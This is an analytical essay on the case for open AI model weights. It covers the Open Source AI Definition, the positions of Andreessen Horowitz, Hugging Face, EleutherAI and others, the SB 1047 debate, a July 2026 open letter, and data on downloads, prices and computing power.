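# The case for open weights made by Andreessen Horowitz, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and the Open Source Initiative

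## What open weights means and who is asking for it

Open weights are the internal numbers of an AI model, published for anyone to download. A developer trains a model by feeding it data and adjusting billions of these numbers until the model gives useful output. Anyone who has the weights, and computers powerful enough to load them, can run the model and change it. Meta has published the weights of its Llama models, and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek have also published weights. The companies behind ChatGPT and Claude keep those models' weights private and sell access through their own services, so those models are called closed.

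A loose group of investors, technologists and open-source organisations argues that the weights of advanced models should be free to download. Some extend the argument to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Several think it would be more dangerous for a few closed companies to control such AI than for anyone to be able to run it. Their opponents answer that nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights are released. The advocates hold different positions and define "open" differently.

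### What a downloader can do that a customer cannot

When a customer of a closed service sends a request over the internet, the company runs the model on its own machines and returns the answer. The company can log or refuse the request, raise the price, close the account or retire the model.

Someone who has downloaded the weights avoids all of this. They can run the model on their own hardware and pay only for the machines and electricity, as the Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) explains. If they do, they don't have to send any text to an outside company. They can also choose a third party to host the model. And they can fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples to adjust the weights for a particular job. Some closed services also sell fine-tuning, but the customer's data goes to the provider, which can refuse the job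 and keeps the resulting weights.

The same access lets anyone who downloads the weights remove the model's safeguards. The developer of a closed model usually trains it to refuse harmful requests and also runs filters on its own servers. Downloaded weights don't include such filters, and further training can overwrite the refusals. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI named "the removal of safeguards within the model" as a security risk of publishing weights. In *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, a policy paper for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) quote that passage and reply that the government's later review found the added risks smaller than people had feared.

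A downloader also keeps the model for good. A developer who regrets a release can do little more than delete the original file. Every download is a complete copy that runs without any connection to the developer, so the developer has no list of who has one and cannot turn it off. The developer can release a corrected version, but it only helps with people who choose to install it. A closed developer that discovers a dangerous flaw can change the model for all its customers at once. Meta lost this control over its first Llama model in early 2023, when it gave the weights to approved researchers and a copy was circulating on file-sharing networks within about a week.

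Developers cannot use licences to recall released weights either. Ramaswamy and Perault write that open source licences are irrevocable by definition, and conclude that a law requiring developers to revoke them would amount to a ban. A developer that drafts its own licence, as Meta did for Llama, can reserve the right to end it when a user breaks the terms. This gives the developer a claim against a user it can identify, but does not remove the copies already downloaded. This permanence protects businesses that build on a model, but it also prevents developers from undoing a mistaken release.

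### The advocates

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) in California in 2009. The firm invests in AI startups, including some that publish weights, such as the French developer Mistral. In Washington it lobbies for "Little Tech", its name for startups as opposed to large established technology companies.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that took shape on Twitter in 2022. Its best-known founder is the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who posted as "Beff Jezos". Its adherents want technology, especially AI, to advance as fast as possible. The movement has no membership or agreed programme, so a statement by one adherent does not commit the others to it.

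Hugging Face began in New York in 2016, making a chatbot app for teenagers, and grew into the main website where developers publish and download open models. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) reports that the site has more than two million models. Clem Delangue, one of the company's three founders, is its chief executive and most prominent public voice.

EleutherAI started in 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord. They set out to reproduce GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had described that year and offered only as a service. They published smaller models, including GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, and later set up a non-profit research institute, which Stella Biderman directs.

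The Open Source Initiative (OSI) is a non-profit founded in 1998. It maintains the Open Source Definition, ten conditions that a software licence must meet, and approves licences that meet them.

These organizations want openness for different reasons. The startups that Andreessen Horowitz invests in benefit from free models to build on, and Hugging Face's business depends on people publishing models. EleutherAI's researchers need to see inside the models they study. The Open Source Initiative wants to protect the meaning of the term "open source."

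### The Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition on 28 October 2024. The difficulty came from the OSI's own rule for software, which requires developers to supply source code in the form a programmer would prefer for modifying the program. When drafting began, according to the OSI's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, nobody was sure what that form was for an AI system.

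In the text of the definition, the Open Source Initiative starts from four freedoms. Anyone may use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works and inspect its components, modify it for any purpose, and share it with or without changes. For people to be able to exercise those freedoms, the developer has to publish three things:

- The parameters, meaning the weights and other configuration settings, under terms that the OSI approves. These might include checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights from key stages of training.
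- The complete source code for training and running the system, under an OSI-approved licence. This covers the code that processed and filtered the data, the training settings, the testing code and the model's architecture.
- "Data information", which is a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to "build a substantially equivalent system".

The requirements apply to components as well as whole systems, so "Open Source weights" must come with the code and data information used to produce them. A developer who publishes only a weights file has released open weights, but they don't qualify as "Open Source weights", however permissive the licence.

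To provide data information, the developer must describe all the data used, including any it cannot share. The description must cover the data's source, scope and characteristics, and how the developer obtained, selected, labelled, processed and filtered it. The developer must also list all training data that is publicly available or obtainable from third parties, even for a fee, and say where to get it.

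In its FAQ, the Open Source Initiative adds that developers must share any data that everyone may legally copy and pass on. That seems stricter than the definition, which only requires developers to list such data. Data that a developer cannot legally share, such as patient records, may stay private. The developer must then describe the data well enough that a hospital, for example, could build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients' records.

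The Open Source Initiative (OSI) has a legal and a technical argument for letting developers withhold training data. The legal argument is that developers often have permission to train on data but not to republish it. Its *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) cites European copyright law, which allows training on copyrighted material but not redistributing it, and patients who agree to the use of their records but not to their publication. The technical argument is that training data is not equivalent to source code, because people who modify a finished model do not necessarily go back to the original data.

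The technical argument rests partly on a vote held in early 2024, when volunteers in four working groups chose which components a person needs in order to use, study, modify and share a system. Training datasets were rated "maybe required", below training code and parameters. The Open Source Initiative says in its final report that it arbitrarily set the cutoff for required components above datasets, to find out whether any clearly non-open model would then qualify as open.

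### Which models passed

Volunteers then checked 13 systems whose makers called them open. Pythia (EleutherAI), OLMo (the Allen Institute for AI, or Ai2), Amber and CrystalCoder (LLM360) and T5 (Google) passed. BLOOM, Starcoder2 and Falcon would probably have passed with different legal terms. Llama 2 (Meta), Grok (X), Phi-2 (Microsoft) and Mixtral (Mistral) failed.

Pythia and OLMo passed because their makers had published the required code and documentation along with the weights. The Open Source Initiative observed in a later forum post, *The Open Source AI Definition used in the wild*, that the systems that qualified also release their training datasets, which the definition does not require.

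Llama 2 lacked required components, partly because proof about its training data was missing, according to Information Age's *Tech giants fall short of new open source AI standard*. Its licence was a separate obstacle. Stefano Maffulli, then the OSI's executive director, pointed out in *Moving a step closer to defining Open Source AI* that Meta restricts the fields in which people may use its models, which conflicts with the freedom to use a system for any purpose.

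Mixtral's failure is more instructive because Mistral had released the weights under a standard open source licence. The Open Source Initiative's *Initial Report on Definition Validation* and the discussion under it attribute the failure to Mistral not having released its data pre-processing code under an approved licence. The OSI took that finding from an outside list comparing the openness of language models.

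These results deserve only modest weight. The reviewers worked from drafts 0.0.6 to 0.0.8, and most could not finish because they could not find the documents. Three of Pythia's four reviewers worked at EleutherAI, and two of Llama 2's four worked at Meta. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) says the results "are not certifications of any kind". The OSI also describes the question for this phase as whether dropping the dataset requirement would keep Pythia, whose dataset faces a legal challenge in the United States, while still excluding Grok, Phi and Llama. Because the drafters had those outcomes in mind, reaching them is weak evidence that the definition sorts models well.

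Few prominent developers have tried to meet the standard since. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the data recipe the OSI wants. So most of what people call open source AI is open weights.

### Too weak or too strict

Free-software critics think the OSI conceded too much. The Free Software Foundation, whose definition is the source of the four freedoms, said in October 2024 that a machine-learning application is not free unless its training data is free as well. The OSI's final report records similar arguments that developers should release all the data and that outsiders should be able to reproduce a system from the original data and scripts. It also records complaints that voting was the wrong method and that the selection of volunteers was biased.

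The Open Source Initiative replies that requiring the release of all training data would limit open source AI to models that can be trained on open data alone, which it calls a tiny niche. It adds that its definition of open source software never required full reproducibility, and that stricter bodies are free to add their own requirements.

This answer is fair if the aim is to modify a model, but less convincing if the aim is to study one. To show what open source offers beyond open weights, the Open Source Initiative itself cites an experiment on OLMo that required the full training dataset. Researchers inserted new information into the training data and watched the model memorise or forget it. A developer whose data can't be shared could satisfy version 1.0 even though outsiders would be unable to repeat the experiment.

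Meta objected from the other side, according to SiliconANGLE's *OSI clarifies what makes AI systems open-source* (2024). It immediately rejected the definition, saying that no single definition of open source AI exists and that earlier ones do not fit the complexity of current models. Joomla Community Magazine reported a related concern, that the definition is too restrictive because no major commercial release meets it. The label has legal consequences, since the European Union's AI Act contains exemptions for open source AI. The Open Source Initiative answers that a system either is open source or is not, and that hidden limits on use defeat the purpose of such exemptions.

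EleutherAI and the Mozilla Foundation were among the organisations that endorsed the definition at its launch. Neither Hugging Face nor a16z was on the list of endorsers. In August 2026, the policy paper *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) urged the EU to adopt the OSI's definition as a minimum condition for funding, though it called the meaning of the term unsettled.

The OSI planned to update its Open Source AI Definition by the last quarter of 2026, according to Joomla Community Magazine. That autumn it held the first of a series of discussions on the definition's future, which it announced in *Open Source AI Salons* (2026). Version 1.0 was still the version on its website on 1 December, the date of the OSI's *ATO 2026* (2026).

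### What the definition does not settle

The definition sets the conditions a system must meet to be called open source. It does not recommend that anyone release anything, and it does not mention AGI. A company could build AGI and keep it closed without breaching the definition, provided it did not call the system open source. Asked why the text has no safety or risk limits, the Open Source Initiative says that responsible development and government regulation "are a separate conversation".

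In its *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026), the Open Source Initiative joined a university-led group in backing calls for more open American models, on grounds of competition, local control and cost. Endorsers of the definition have not signed up to this policy position, which concerns present-day models.

In a footnote, a16z's Ramaswamy and Perault acknowledge the OSI's definition but say they use "open" for a wide range of approaches, including some that others would not call open source. They describe openness as closer to a spectrum than a binary, a view the OSI rejects. Their paper treats DeepSeek as a leading example of open source AI because it released its weights. This broader usage also affects their argument. One benefit they claim for open source is that outsiders can read the code and find its flaws, but someone who has only the weights cannot read the training code or check the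 data.

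## What the advocates have said, document by document

### Andreessen's essays

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay a16z published in June 2023, Marc Andreessen considers five fears about AI and rejects four: that it will kill everyone, flood society with harmful content, destroy jobs or cause crippling inequality. He calls the first a category error, because he sees AI as software that people own and control, with no goals of its own. He accepts the fifth, that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments. His remedy is to enforce existing laws, which he believes already forbid every bad use anyone has proposed, and to use AI defensively, for example against hackers and biological attacks. He also considers restriction hopeless, since anyone can learn to build AI from free courses and published code.

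The Decoder's *Will AI save the world* summarises the plan that closes the essay. Andreessen wants both big AI companies and startups to build aggressively. He would not let the big companies form a government-protected cartel or achieve regulatory capture, in which established firms shape rules to protect themselves from competitors. He argues that open source AI should "freely proliferate", with no regulatory barriers. He took the same position in a statement to the US Senate in October 2023.

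Andreessen asks governments to leave both open developers and closed labs alone. The greatest risk he names is that China achieves global dominance in AI. He does not address the problem that open weights could add to this risk, since a Chinese lab can download an American model as easily as anyone else can.

Andreessen's answer on inequality creates another difficulty for the case for open weights. He argues that the owner of a technology gets richest by selling it to as many people as possible, so every technology ends up in everyone's hands. His evidence from AI is that people could already use Microsoft's Bing and Google's Bard for free. Both were closed services, so if he is right, closed models spread their benefits widely as long as no government shields their owners from competition, and much of the reason to worry about closed labs disappears.

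Two later texts criticise monopolies and regulatory capture but never mention open source or open weights. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) lists both among his enemies, along with cartels and central planning. Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, he argues that central planners can never know enough to run an economy. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) write that successful startups grow dominant and then lobby for rules that new startups cannot meet, resulting in "government-enforced monopolies and cartels".

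Both texts oppose concentrated economic power, but mainly the kind that arises when the state protects large firms. To support publishing weights on these grounds, they would have to show that closed models lead to monopoly even in a free market. But Andreessen writes in his manifesto that markets prevent monopolies.

### The campaign against SB 1047

Andreessen Horowitz linked its opposition to regulatory capture with its defense of open models when it fought SB 1047, a California bill that State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The bill would have required developers to protect against people misusing or modifying their models for certain harmful purposes, and to take reasonable care that others could trace a model's actions back to it.

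In a letter to Wiener on 2 August, a16z (2024) argued that SB 1047 would hinder innovation and weaken America's lead in AI. In the 14-page letter, the firm also objected that the bill favoured closed models over open ones and was "troublingly vague", according to Pirate Wires' *Groundswell of opposition to AI bill 1047*. In *SB 1047*, an interview on a16z's website, the partner Anjney Midha called the bill "blatant regulatory capture". He expected large companies with many lawyers to shape its definitions to their advantage, while startups, academics and open source researchers lost out.

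The complaint about open models has substance, because an open developer cannot watch what its users do. Ramaswamy and Perault quote Ben Brooks, then at Stability AI, who compared tracing a model's outputs to asking a paper company to monitor what its customers write. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* reports that Wiener said at a public event that his goal was "not to shut down open source". The next speaker, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng, said he would have a hard time knowing how to comply.

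The charge of regulatory capture is weaker. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047* points out that OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the leading companies wanted it to keep out competitors. Elon Musk's xAI supported it, and so eventually did Anthropic, the developer of Claude. A large firm can still gain from a rule it opposed if compliance costs its smaller rivals more, but the governor vetoed the bill, so nobody could test that prediction.

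By December 2024 one of a16z's most forceful opponents of the bill, Martin Casado, was telling an audience that he was tired of venture capitalists leading the debate on regulation, according to Brice (2024), in *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation*. The firm did not withdraw from it. In their April 2026 paper, Ramaswamy and Perault turned the objections to SB 1047 into a programme:

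- Governments should regulate harmful use and leave development alone. Open developers should not be liable for what others do with their models.
- Lawmakers should not ban open models. They should also avoid "bans in disguise", meaning rules that an open developer cannot obey, such as a duty to revoke licences.
- Governments should support American open models. They could consider open tools on equal terms when buying software, release their own AI tools, and fund a national institute offering startups and researchers affordable computing power.

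Ramaswamy and Perault support open models mainly because of competition with China, whose developers they believe lead in open models. They also argue that open models reduce market concentration, which goes further than Andreessen did in 2023. On safety, they rely on the government review that followed President Biden's 2023 order. The reviewers focused on marginal risk, meaning the harm that open release adds to what closed models and other existing tools already make possible, and recommended monitoring open models without restricting them. They were assessing the models of the time, so their recommendation is of little use in judging the risks of AGI.

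### Hugging Face and e/acc

Clem Delangue put a more moderate case to Congress on 22 June 2023, at a hearing published as the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He argued that openness gives academics, non-profits and policymakers what they need to "counterbalance the power of big private companies". Like a16z, he wanted lawmakers to regulate particular uses, as they do with software. But he described Hugging Face's approach as "ethical openness", whose safeguards included staged release, in which a developer widens access step by step. He did not mention AGI in his opening statement, and he did not ask developers to publish every model at once.

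At that hearing, Jason Matheny, president of the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, identified a weakness in regulating only how models are used. He said that for the largest models "we may not know enough in advance" to specify the uses that matter, and he favoured testing models before developers deploy them. His point applies most strongly to open weights, because developers cannot recall them after release.

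By June 2026, Delangue had strengthened his claim, calling the concentration of power, capabilities and wealth the biggest risk of AI. That month Thomas Wolf, another Hugging Face founder, made an argument about who will have access to AI in the age of AGI. In July, *Hugging Face's CEO on Open Source AI, Model Routing* (Delangue, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), an episode of a16z's podcast, covered why Delangue considers competition essential to the industry. Six days later, *Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026) discussed what happens if a few leading labs come to dominate.

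The e/acc version is more political. Guillaume Verdon has argued in interviews that centralised control of AI is itself a danger and that individuals need their own AI as a counterweight to governments and large companies. Andreessen endorses accelerationism in his manifesto and puts Verdon's alias at the top of a list of "patron saints". However, he is endorsing speed, which a closed lab can also achieve.

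### EleutherAI

EleutherAI's original case was about research. *Why Release a Large Language Model* (2021), written by EleutherAI co-founder Connor Leahy (InfoQ, 2021), gives three reasons for the group to release its models. First, researchers without much money need access to the weights of large models to study how they work and how they might become dangerous. Second, withholding a copy of GPT-3 would achieve little, because OpenAI had already shown how simple such a model was to build, and the most dangerous actors could pay to build one. Third, society has to develop defences against machine-written disinformation whether or not any one group delays a release.

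Leahy's essay is one of the few texts by an advocate that sets a limit on what to release. Leahy was confident that models of GPT-3's size could not end the world, because GPT-3 had existed for some time and had not done so. But he wrote that EleutherAI would not release a "truly unprecedentedly large model", such as one with a quadrillion parameters, more than 5,000 times as many as GPT-3, because nobody could know what it might do. An argument from experience with existing models cannot justify releasing the first AGI, and Leahy did not claim that it could.

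Connor Leahy later became a prominent opponent of racing to AGI. Buteau's *Lessons from Connor Leahy* reports his view that building ever more capable AI without a matching ability to control it creates serious risk. In 2024 he co-wrote *The Compendium*, which Prometheus Root's *Connor Leahy* describes as a full case that AI could cause human extinction. He is now US executive director of ControlAI, which campaigns on the risks of superintelligent AI. He already considered AI safety possibly the most important problem to work on when he wrote his earlier essay, so his views have changed less than they appear to have.

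EleutherAI continued to argue for openness under Stella Biderman. Her statement to a Senate forum, *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, argues that closed models are not safe and that their dangers "are Just Hidden". She writes that people easily get round the safety filters on commercial models and that companies regularly suspend the accounts of researchers who probe them. She asks for publicly funded computing power and legal clarity about training on copyrighted material. These points support giving researchers more access, but she does not argue that concentrated control of AGI would be worse than releasing it.

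### The July 2026 letter

In July 2026, most of these groups signed the same open letter, which urged Washington to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, shared it on 24 July. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the letter was prompted by Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that had come close to the performance of leading American models. US officials were also reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open models.

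The signers argue that open weights make AI cheaper to adopt, increase competition and free customers from dependence on one provider. They say competition keeps the gains of AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands". They also defend distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. US officials had accused Chinese developers of using it to copy American models.

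The signers concede more about safety than Andreessen did in 2023. They write that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", including modified versions that are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that closed models can also fail or be breached. They say relying on a few closed models makes this worse by creating single points of failure. The letter does not mention AGI.

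The launch version of the open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has 25 signers, including Andreessen Horowitz, Hugging Face, Meta, Microsoft and Mozilla. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google joined over the following weekend. Early accounts therefore leave OpenAI out. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) counted 235 signers by 2 August. The longer list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) also includes EleutherAI, but not Anthropic or the Open Source Initiative.

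Signing did not commit a company to much. Two days before the launch, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described both labs as warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and OpenAI then signed. Huang himself wrote that the world needs both closed and open models at the frontier (Fortune, 2026), a position companies could agree with while keeping their own best models closed.

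### Do closed labs want open models outlawed?

Some supporters of open weights accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models* that the company "has never advocated for a ban". He calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also says that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wants tighter controls on selling chips to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

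The public record therefore does not support the charge as literally stated. Ramaswamy and Perault cite Amodei's earlier Senate testimony that bad actors could repurpose open models for biological attacks, but that warning is not a call for prohibition. OpenAI and Google signed a letter against restrictions.

A narrower charge, that mandatory tests could shut out open models, is harder to dismiss. Amodei himself says it is very difficult to apply guardrails to open models or monitor their use. If a test required safeguards that users could not remove, a capable open model might be unable to pass, and a16z would presumably call that a ban in disguise. Amodei answers that testing should determine whether the extra risk is real and whether developers can reduce it. He also points to industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. Closed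 labs would still gain commercially if regulators held back their open competitors, which is a reason to examine how the tests are designed but does not show that the risks are invented.

### The argument in steps

None of these texts contains the whole case. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. *Advanced AI gives great power to whoever controls it.* Almost everyone accepts this, including Amodei. Andreessen expects AI to become the "control layer" for everything, though he denies that it could ever act on goals of its own.
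2. *Closed weights concentrate that power in a few companies.* Delangue, Verdon and the signers of the July letter hold some version of this. Biderman objects to a few companies holding most of the research money and computing power. Andreessen's 2023 essay supports it only where governments shield those companies from competition.
3. *Safety rules entrench the leaders.* This is mainly a16z's claim. Leahy's essay and Biderman's statement do not depend on it.
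4. *Law and defensive AI can deal with misuse.* Andreessen holds this without reservation. The July signers stress defence and want protections tied to demonstrated harms. Leahy accepted something like it for models of GPT-3's size, and Amodei doubts it for biology.
5. *So closed control is a greater danger than open release.* Delangue comes nearest to saying this, since calling concentration the biggest risk places it above misuse.

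The conclusion does not follow from the first four steps, even if all of them are true. It compares two dangers, so supporting it requires estimating both for a model of a given capability. One is the danger that the few who control a closed model will abuse their power, and the other is the danger that someone who downloads an open model will abuse theirs. Each estimate must cover how likely the abuse is and how much harm it would do. More powerful AI increases both dangers, because a system that would let one company dominate an economy might also let one small group do enormous damage.

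The claim that safety rules entrench the leading companies, if true, is a reason to oppose those rules or to exempt small developers from them. It gives no company a reason to publish its weights, and a company can keep its model closed even where there are no such rules.

The misuse part of the argument doesn't establish how much harm would get through. A law against building a biological weapon punishes the builder afterwards, and an attack could leave no one alive to prosecute. Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone weaponise a pandemic virus quickly, while vaccines and other defences would take years even in the best case. Defenders may do better in computer security, since they can use the same models to find and fix flaws. But they don't necessarily need public weights for this, because a closed lab can give them access first.

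None of a16z's texts of October 2023, July 2024 and April 2026 estimates both the danger of releasing weights and the danger of concentrated power. The signers of the July letter acknowledge both dangers but measure neither. In his 2021 essay, Leahy compares release with withholding by weighing the damage from release against the value of safety research, but he does not estimate the danger of concentrated power. He claims, without giving a calculation, that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published its paper.

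The comparison also leaves out the options between a few closed labs and weights that anyone can download. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the entrepreneur Andy Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could enable biological weapons and that a few companies are gaining too much control. He rejects "openness at all costs" and argues for a well-funded research commons, where scientists from many institutions would get access to leading models and the computers to work on them. Delangue's staged releases and Biderman's public funding for computing are steps in a similar direction. Konwinski admits that his commons would have a smaller budget than the largest labs, so it might widen access to research without doing much to spread economic power.

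## Market and ownership data: does open release spread control?

Clem Delangue and the signers of the July letter believe that open weights keep the gains of AI from concentrating in a few companies. Data on downloads, prices and ownership can partly test that belief.

### Whose models people download

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analyses Hugging Face's weekly download records from June 2020 to August 2025. Four of the nine authors work at Hugging Face, which has an interest in showing that its platform spreads power. The researchers counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads, which left 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. For most trends, they counted a download only if the model was less than a year old, because automated software keeps fetching old models that hardly anyone uses.

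They measured concentration in two standard ways. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index sums the squares of all market shares, so the largest shares affect it most. It would be 0.25 if four developers each had a quarter of downloads, and 1 if one developer had them all. The Gini coefficient measures inequality across all participants, from 0 (all equal) to 1.

Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had between 40% and 60% of downloads. Then the open image generator Stable Diffusion appeared, and thousands of hobbyists began publishing versions adapted to particular artistic styles. Concentration fell steeply, and developers outside the top 20 went from 20% of downloads to more than half. The change also shows in the kinds of publisher behind the most popular models:

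| Publisher | Share of downloads up to 2022 | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 69.2% | 37.0% |
| Individual users | 16.5% | 38.7% |
| Online communities | 0.0% | 9.6% |
| Universities | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| Non-profits | 4.7% | 5.4% |

Concentration began to rise again in 2025, around Chinese companies. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team together accounted for 14% of recent downloads. In the year to August 2025, China's share was 17.1% and the United States' was 15.8%.

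Open release therefore weakened three American companies' hold on the open part of the market. But much of what independent developers publish is somebody else's model in a more convenient form. Many quantise models, which means storing each weight less precisely so that the model fits on cheaper machines. Three groups that repackage models this way accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. These groups influence which models ordinary users can run, but they depend on companies like DeepSeek to train and publish new ones.

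Downloads are also a poor measure of use, and a worse one of revenue or power. A company can serve a million customers from one download, and a student can download ten models without using any. Longpre and colleagues call downloads "at best proxies for real usage", though they consider their filtered counts the most reliable data available.

A bigger limitation is that the data leave out closed models. Longpre and colleagues cite other research finding that closed models account for 80% of usage and 95% of revenue. Control could spread widely among open developers while a few closed labs still held most of the market.

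### The 2026 updates

In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) put Chinese models at 41% of downloads over the past year. daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* dates that figure to the twelve months ending in February 2026 and gives 36.5% for American models. The 41% figure and the earlier 17% for China were evidently calculated differently, so they don't establish that China's share rose by that much. The earlier calculation attributed 58% of downloads to individuals and online groups with no assigned country, while the later one leaves less than 23% for everyone outside China and the United States.

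*Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026) reports that Delangue repeated the 41% figure in August. It matches the March figure exactly, so it probably comes from the same data. Delangue added that he would not be surprised if Chinese developers began to lead at the frontier by the end of 2026 or during 2027.

Another number in the spring report looks like a mistake. Hugging Face writes that the 200 most downloaded models account for 49.6% of all downloads. Longpre and colleagues report the same percentage for a sample of 2,875 models, which they built by taking the top 200 in each of 265 weeks. That sample is still only about 0.15% of the models on the site, so downloads are concentrated either way. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), Hugging Face's next analysis, covering January to August 2026, found that 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of downloads.

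High concentration among models doesn't necessarily weaken the advocates' case. If everybody uses the same open model, its developer still cannot cut them off or raise the price of the copy they have. But the developer does gain influence over what others build. Ramaswamy and Perault themselves warn that whoever supplies the foundation of AI development can shape its "incentives and norms". They mean this as a reason for America to compete with China, but it also implies that publishing weights can be a way to gain power.

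### Three figures in a16z's paper

The paper by Ramaswamy and Perault uses three statistics that people often repeat. All three measure something narrower than the wording suggests.

They write that 80% of developers building with open source tools use Chinese ones. The figure appears to come from Martin Casado, the a16z partner who fought SB 1047. In 2025 he told *The Economist* that a startup pitching to the firm with an open model had about an 80% chance of using a Chinese one. He later explained that only 20% to 30% of the startups used open models, which would mean that 16% to 24% of all the startups used Chinese ones. The figure was based on an investor's impression of the companies that came to see him rather than on a survey of developers.

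The second claim is that Chinese open models reached a 30% share of all AI use during certain weeks of 2025. It comes from a study by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenRouter, a service through which developers send requests to many models and in which Andreessen Horowitz is an investor. The study counted only the tokens (fragments of text that models process) that passed through OpenRouter, so it missed companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Over the whole year, the Chinese share averaged about 13%. Longpre and colleagues considered using OpenRouter's data but decided against it, because its users and models are limited and its figures are skewed towards models that are hard to buy elsewhere.

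The third claim is that switching from closed to open models in 2025 would have cut average prices by over 70% and saved consumers $25 billion. These numbers match those in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025) by the economists Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue, which also relied on OpenRouter. They found that closed models cost about six times as much as open ones and handled about 80% of tokens. They then asked what would happen if customers switched from closed models to cheaper open ones whenever the open ones scored at least as well on benchmarks.

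In a simplified version of the arithmetic, an open model costs 1 per unit of text and a closed model costs 6. With 80% of use on closed models, the average price is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 1 = 5. Closed models then account for 4.8 of every 5 spent, or 96%, which is close to the 95% revenue share that Longpre and colleagues cite. To cut the average price by 70%, to 1.5, closed models' share of use must fall from 80% to 10%, since 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5. If that 70% is worth $25 billion, total spending before the cut must have been about $36 billion.

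So the estimate requires roughly seven-eighths of closed use to move. It also assumes that:

- benchmark scores capture what customers are paying for;
- moving costs nothing, and customers use the same amount afterwards;
- OpenRouter's customers resemble the rest of the market;
- companies hosting open models could take on all the extra work without raising prices.

The first assumption seems the weakest. Customers who keep paying six times the price may do so out of habit or ignorance, in which case the savings are real. Or they may know that the closed model does their job better. The price data cannot show which is true, so $25 billion is best read as an upper estimate of what customers were giving up.

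The data are also awkward for the advocates. Cheap open models were available throughout 2025, yet closed models still had most of the use and nearly all of the revenue, so availability alone did not spread the money.

### Computing power and the gap at the frontier

The main objection to the dispersal argument is that developers need more than weights. Training a leading model takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, and running one also takes many. Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has a trillion parameters. It uses only 32 billion of them for each token, but the machine has to hold all of them in memory. At one byte each, they take up a terabyte, far more than an ordinary computer has. The median model downloaded in 2025 had 406 million parameters, about 2,500 times fewer than Kimi K2.

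In its spring report, Hugging Face concedes that the open source community has fewer computing resources than the large closed companies, and that this limits what open developers can do.

The shortage of chips also undermines the price argument. In theory, anyone can host an open model, so competition should push its price down towards the cost of running it. In *Open-source AI without Jensen*, the AI researcher Lambert (2026) observes that this has not happened yet. OpenAI and Anthropic are buying so much capacity that the startups hosting open models struggle to get chips, and there is little competition on margins. Lambert supports open models, but he expects the closed labs' economies of scale to win if this continues.

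The best open-weight models also trail the best closed ones. Using an index that combines many benchmarks, the research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the gap averaged about three months. That estimate is over a year old, and the gap varies a lot around the average. Kimi K3 came close to the leading American models in July 2026, but the best open models still trail by some months. Benchmarks may also overstate how good open models are if developers tune for them.

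How much a lag of a few months matters depends on the concern. A hospital that wants to summarise records without depending on OpenAI loses little by using a model that is a few months old. But if one company reaches AGI first and uses it to pull further ahead, a few months could be decisive, and the older open models would offer little protection. Several advocates move from the first case to the second without justifying the step.

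Independent developers are not closing the gap either. Lambert considers Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small the best Western open-weight model in some time, yet far behind Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. He quotes Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, who blames a shortage of talent more than a shortage of money, because most of the best researchers already work at a handful of large labs. The public therefore depends on a few well-funded companies, most of them Chinese, for near-frontier models it can download, and any of these companies could stop releasing them.

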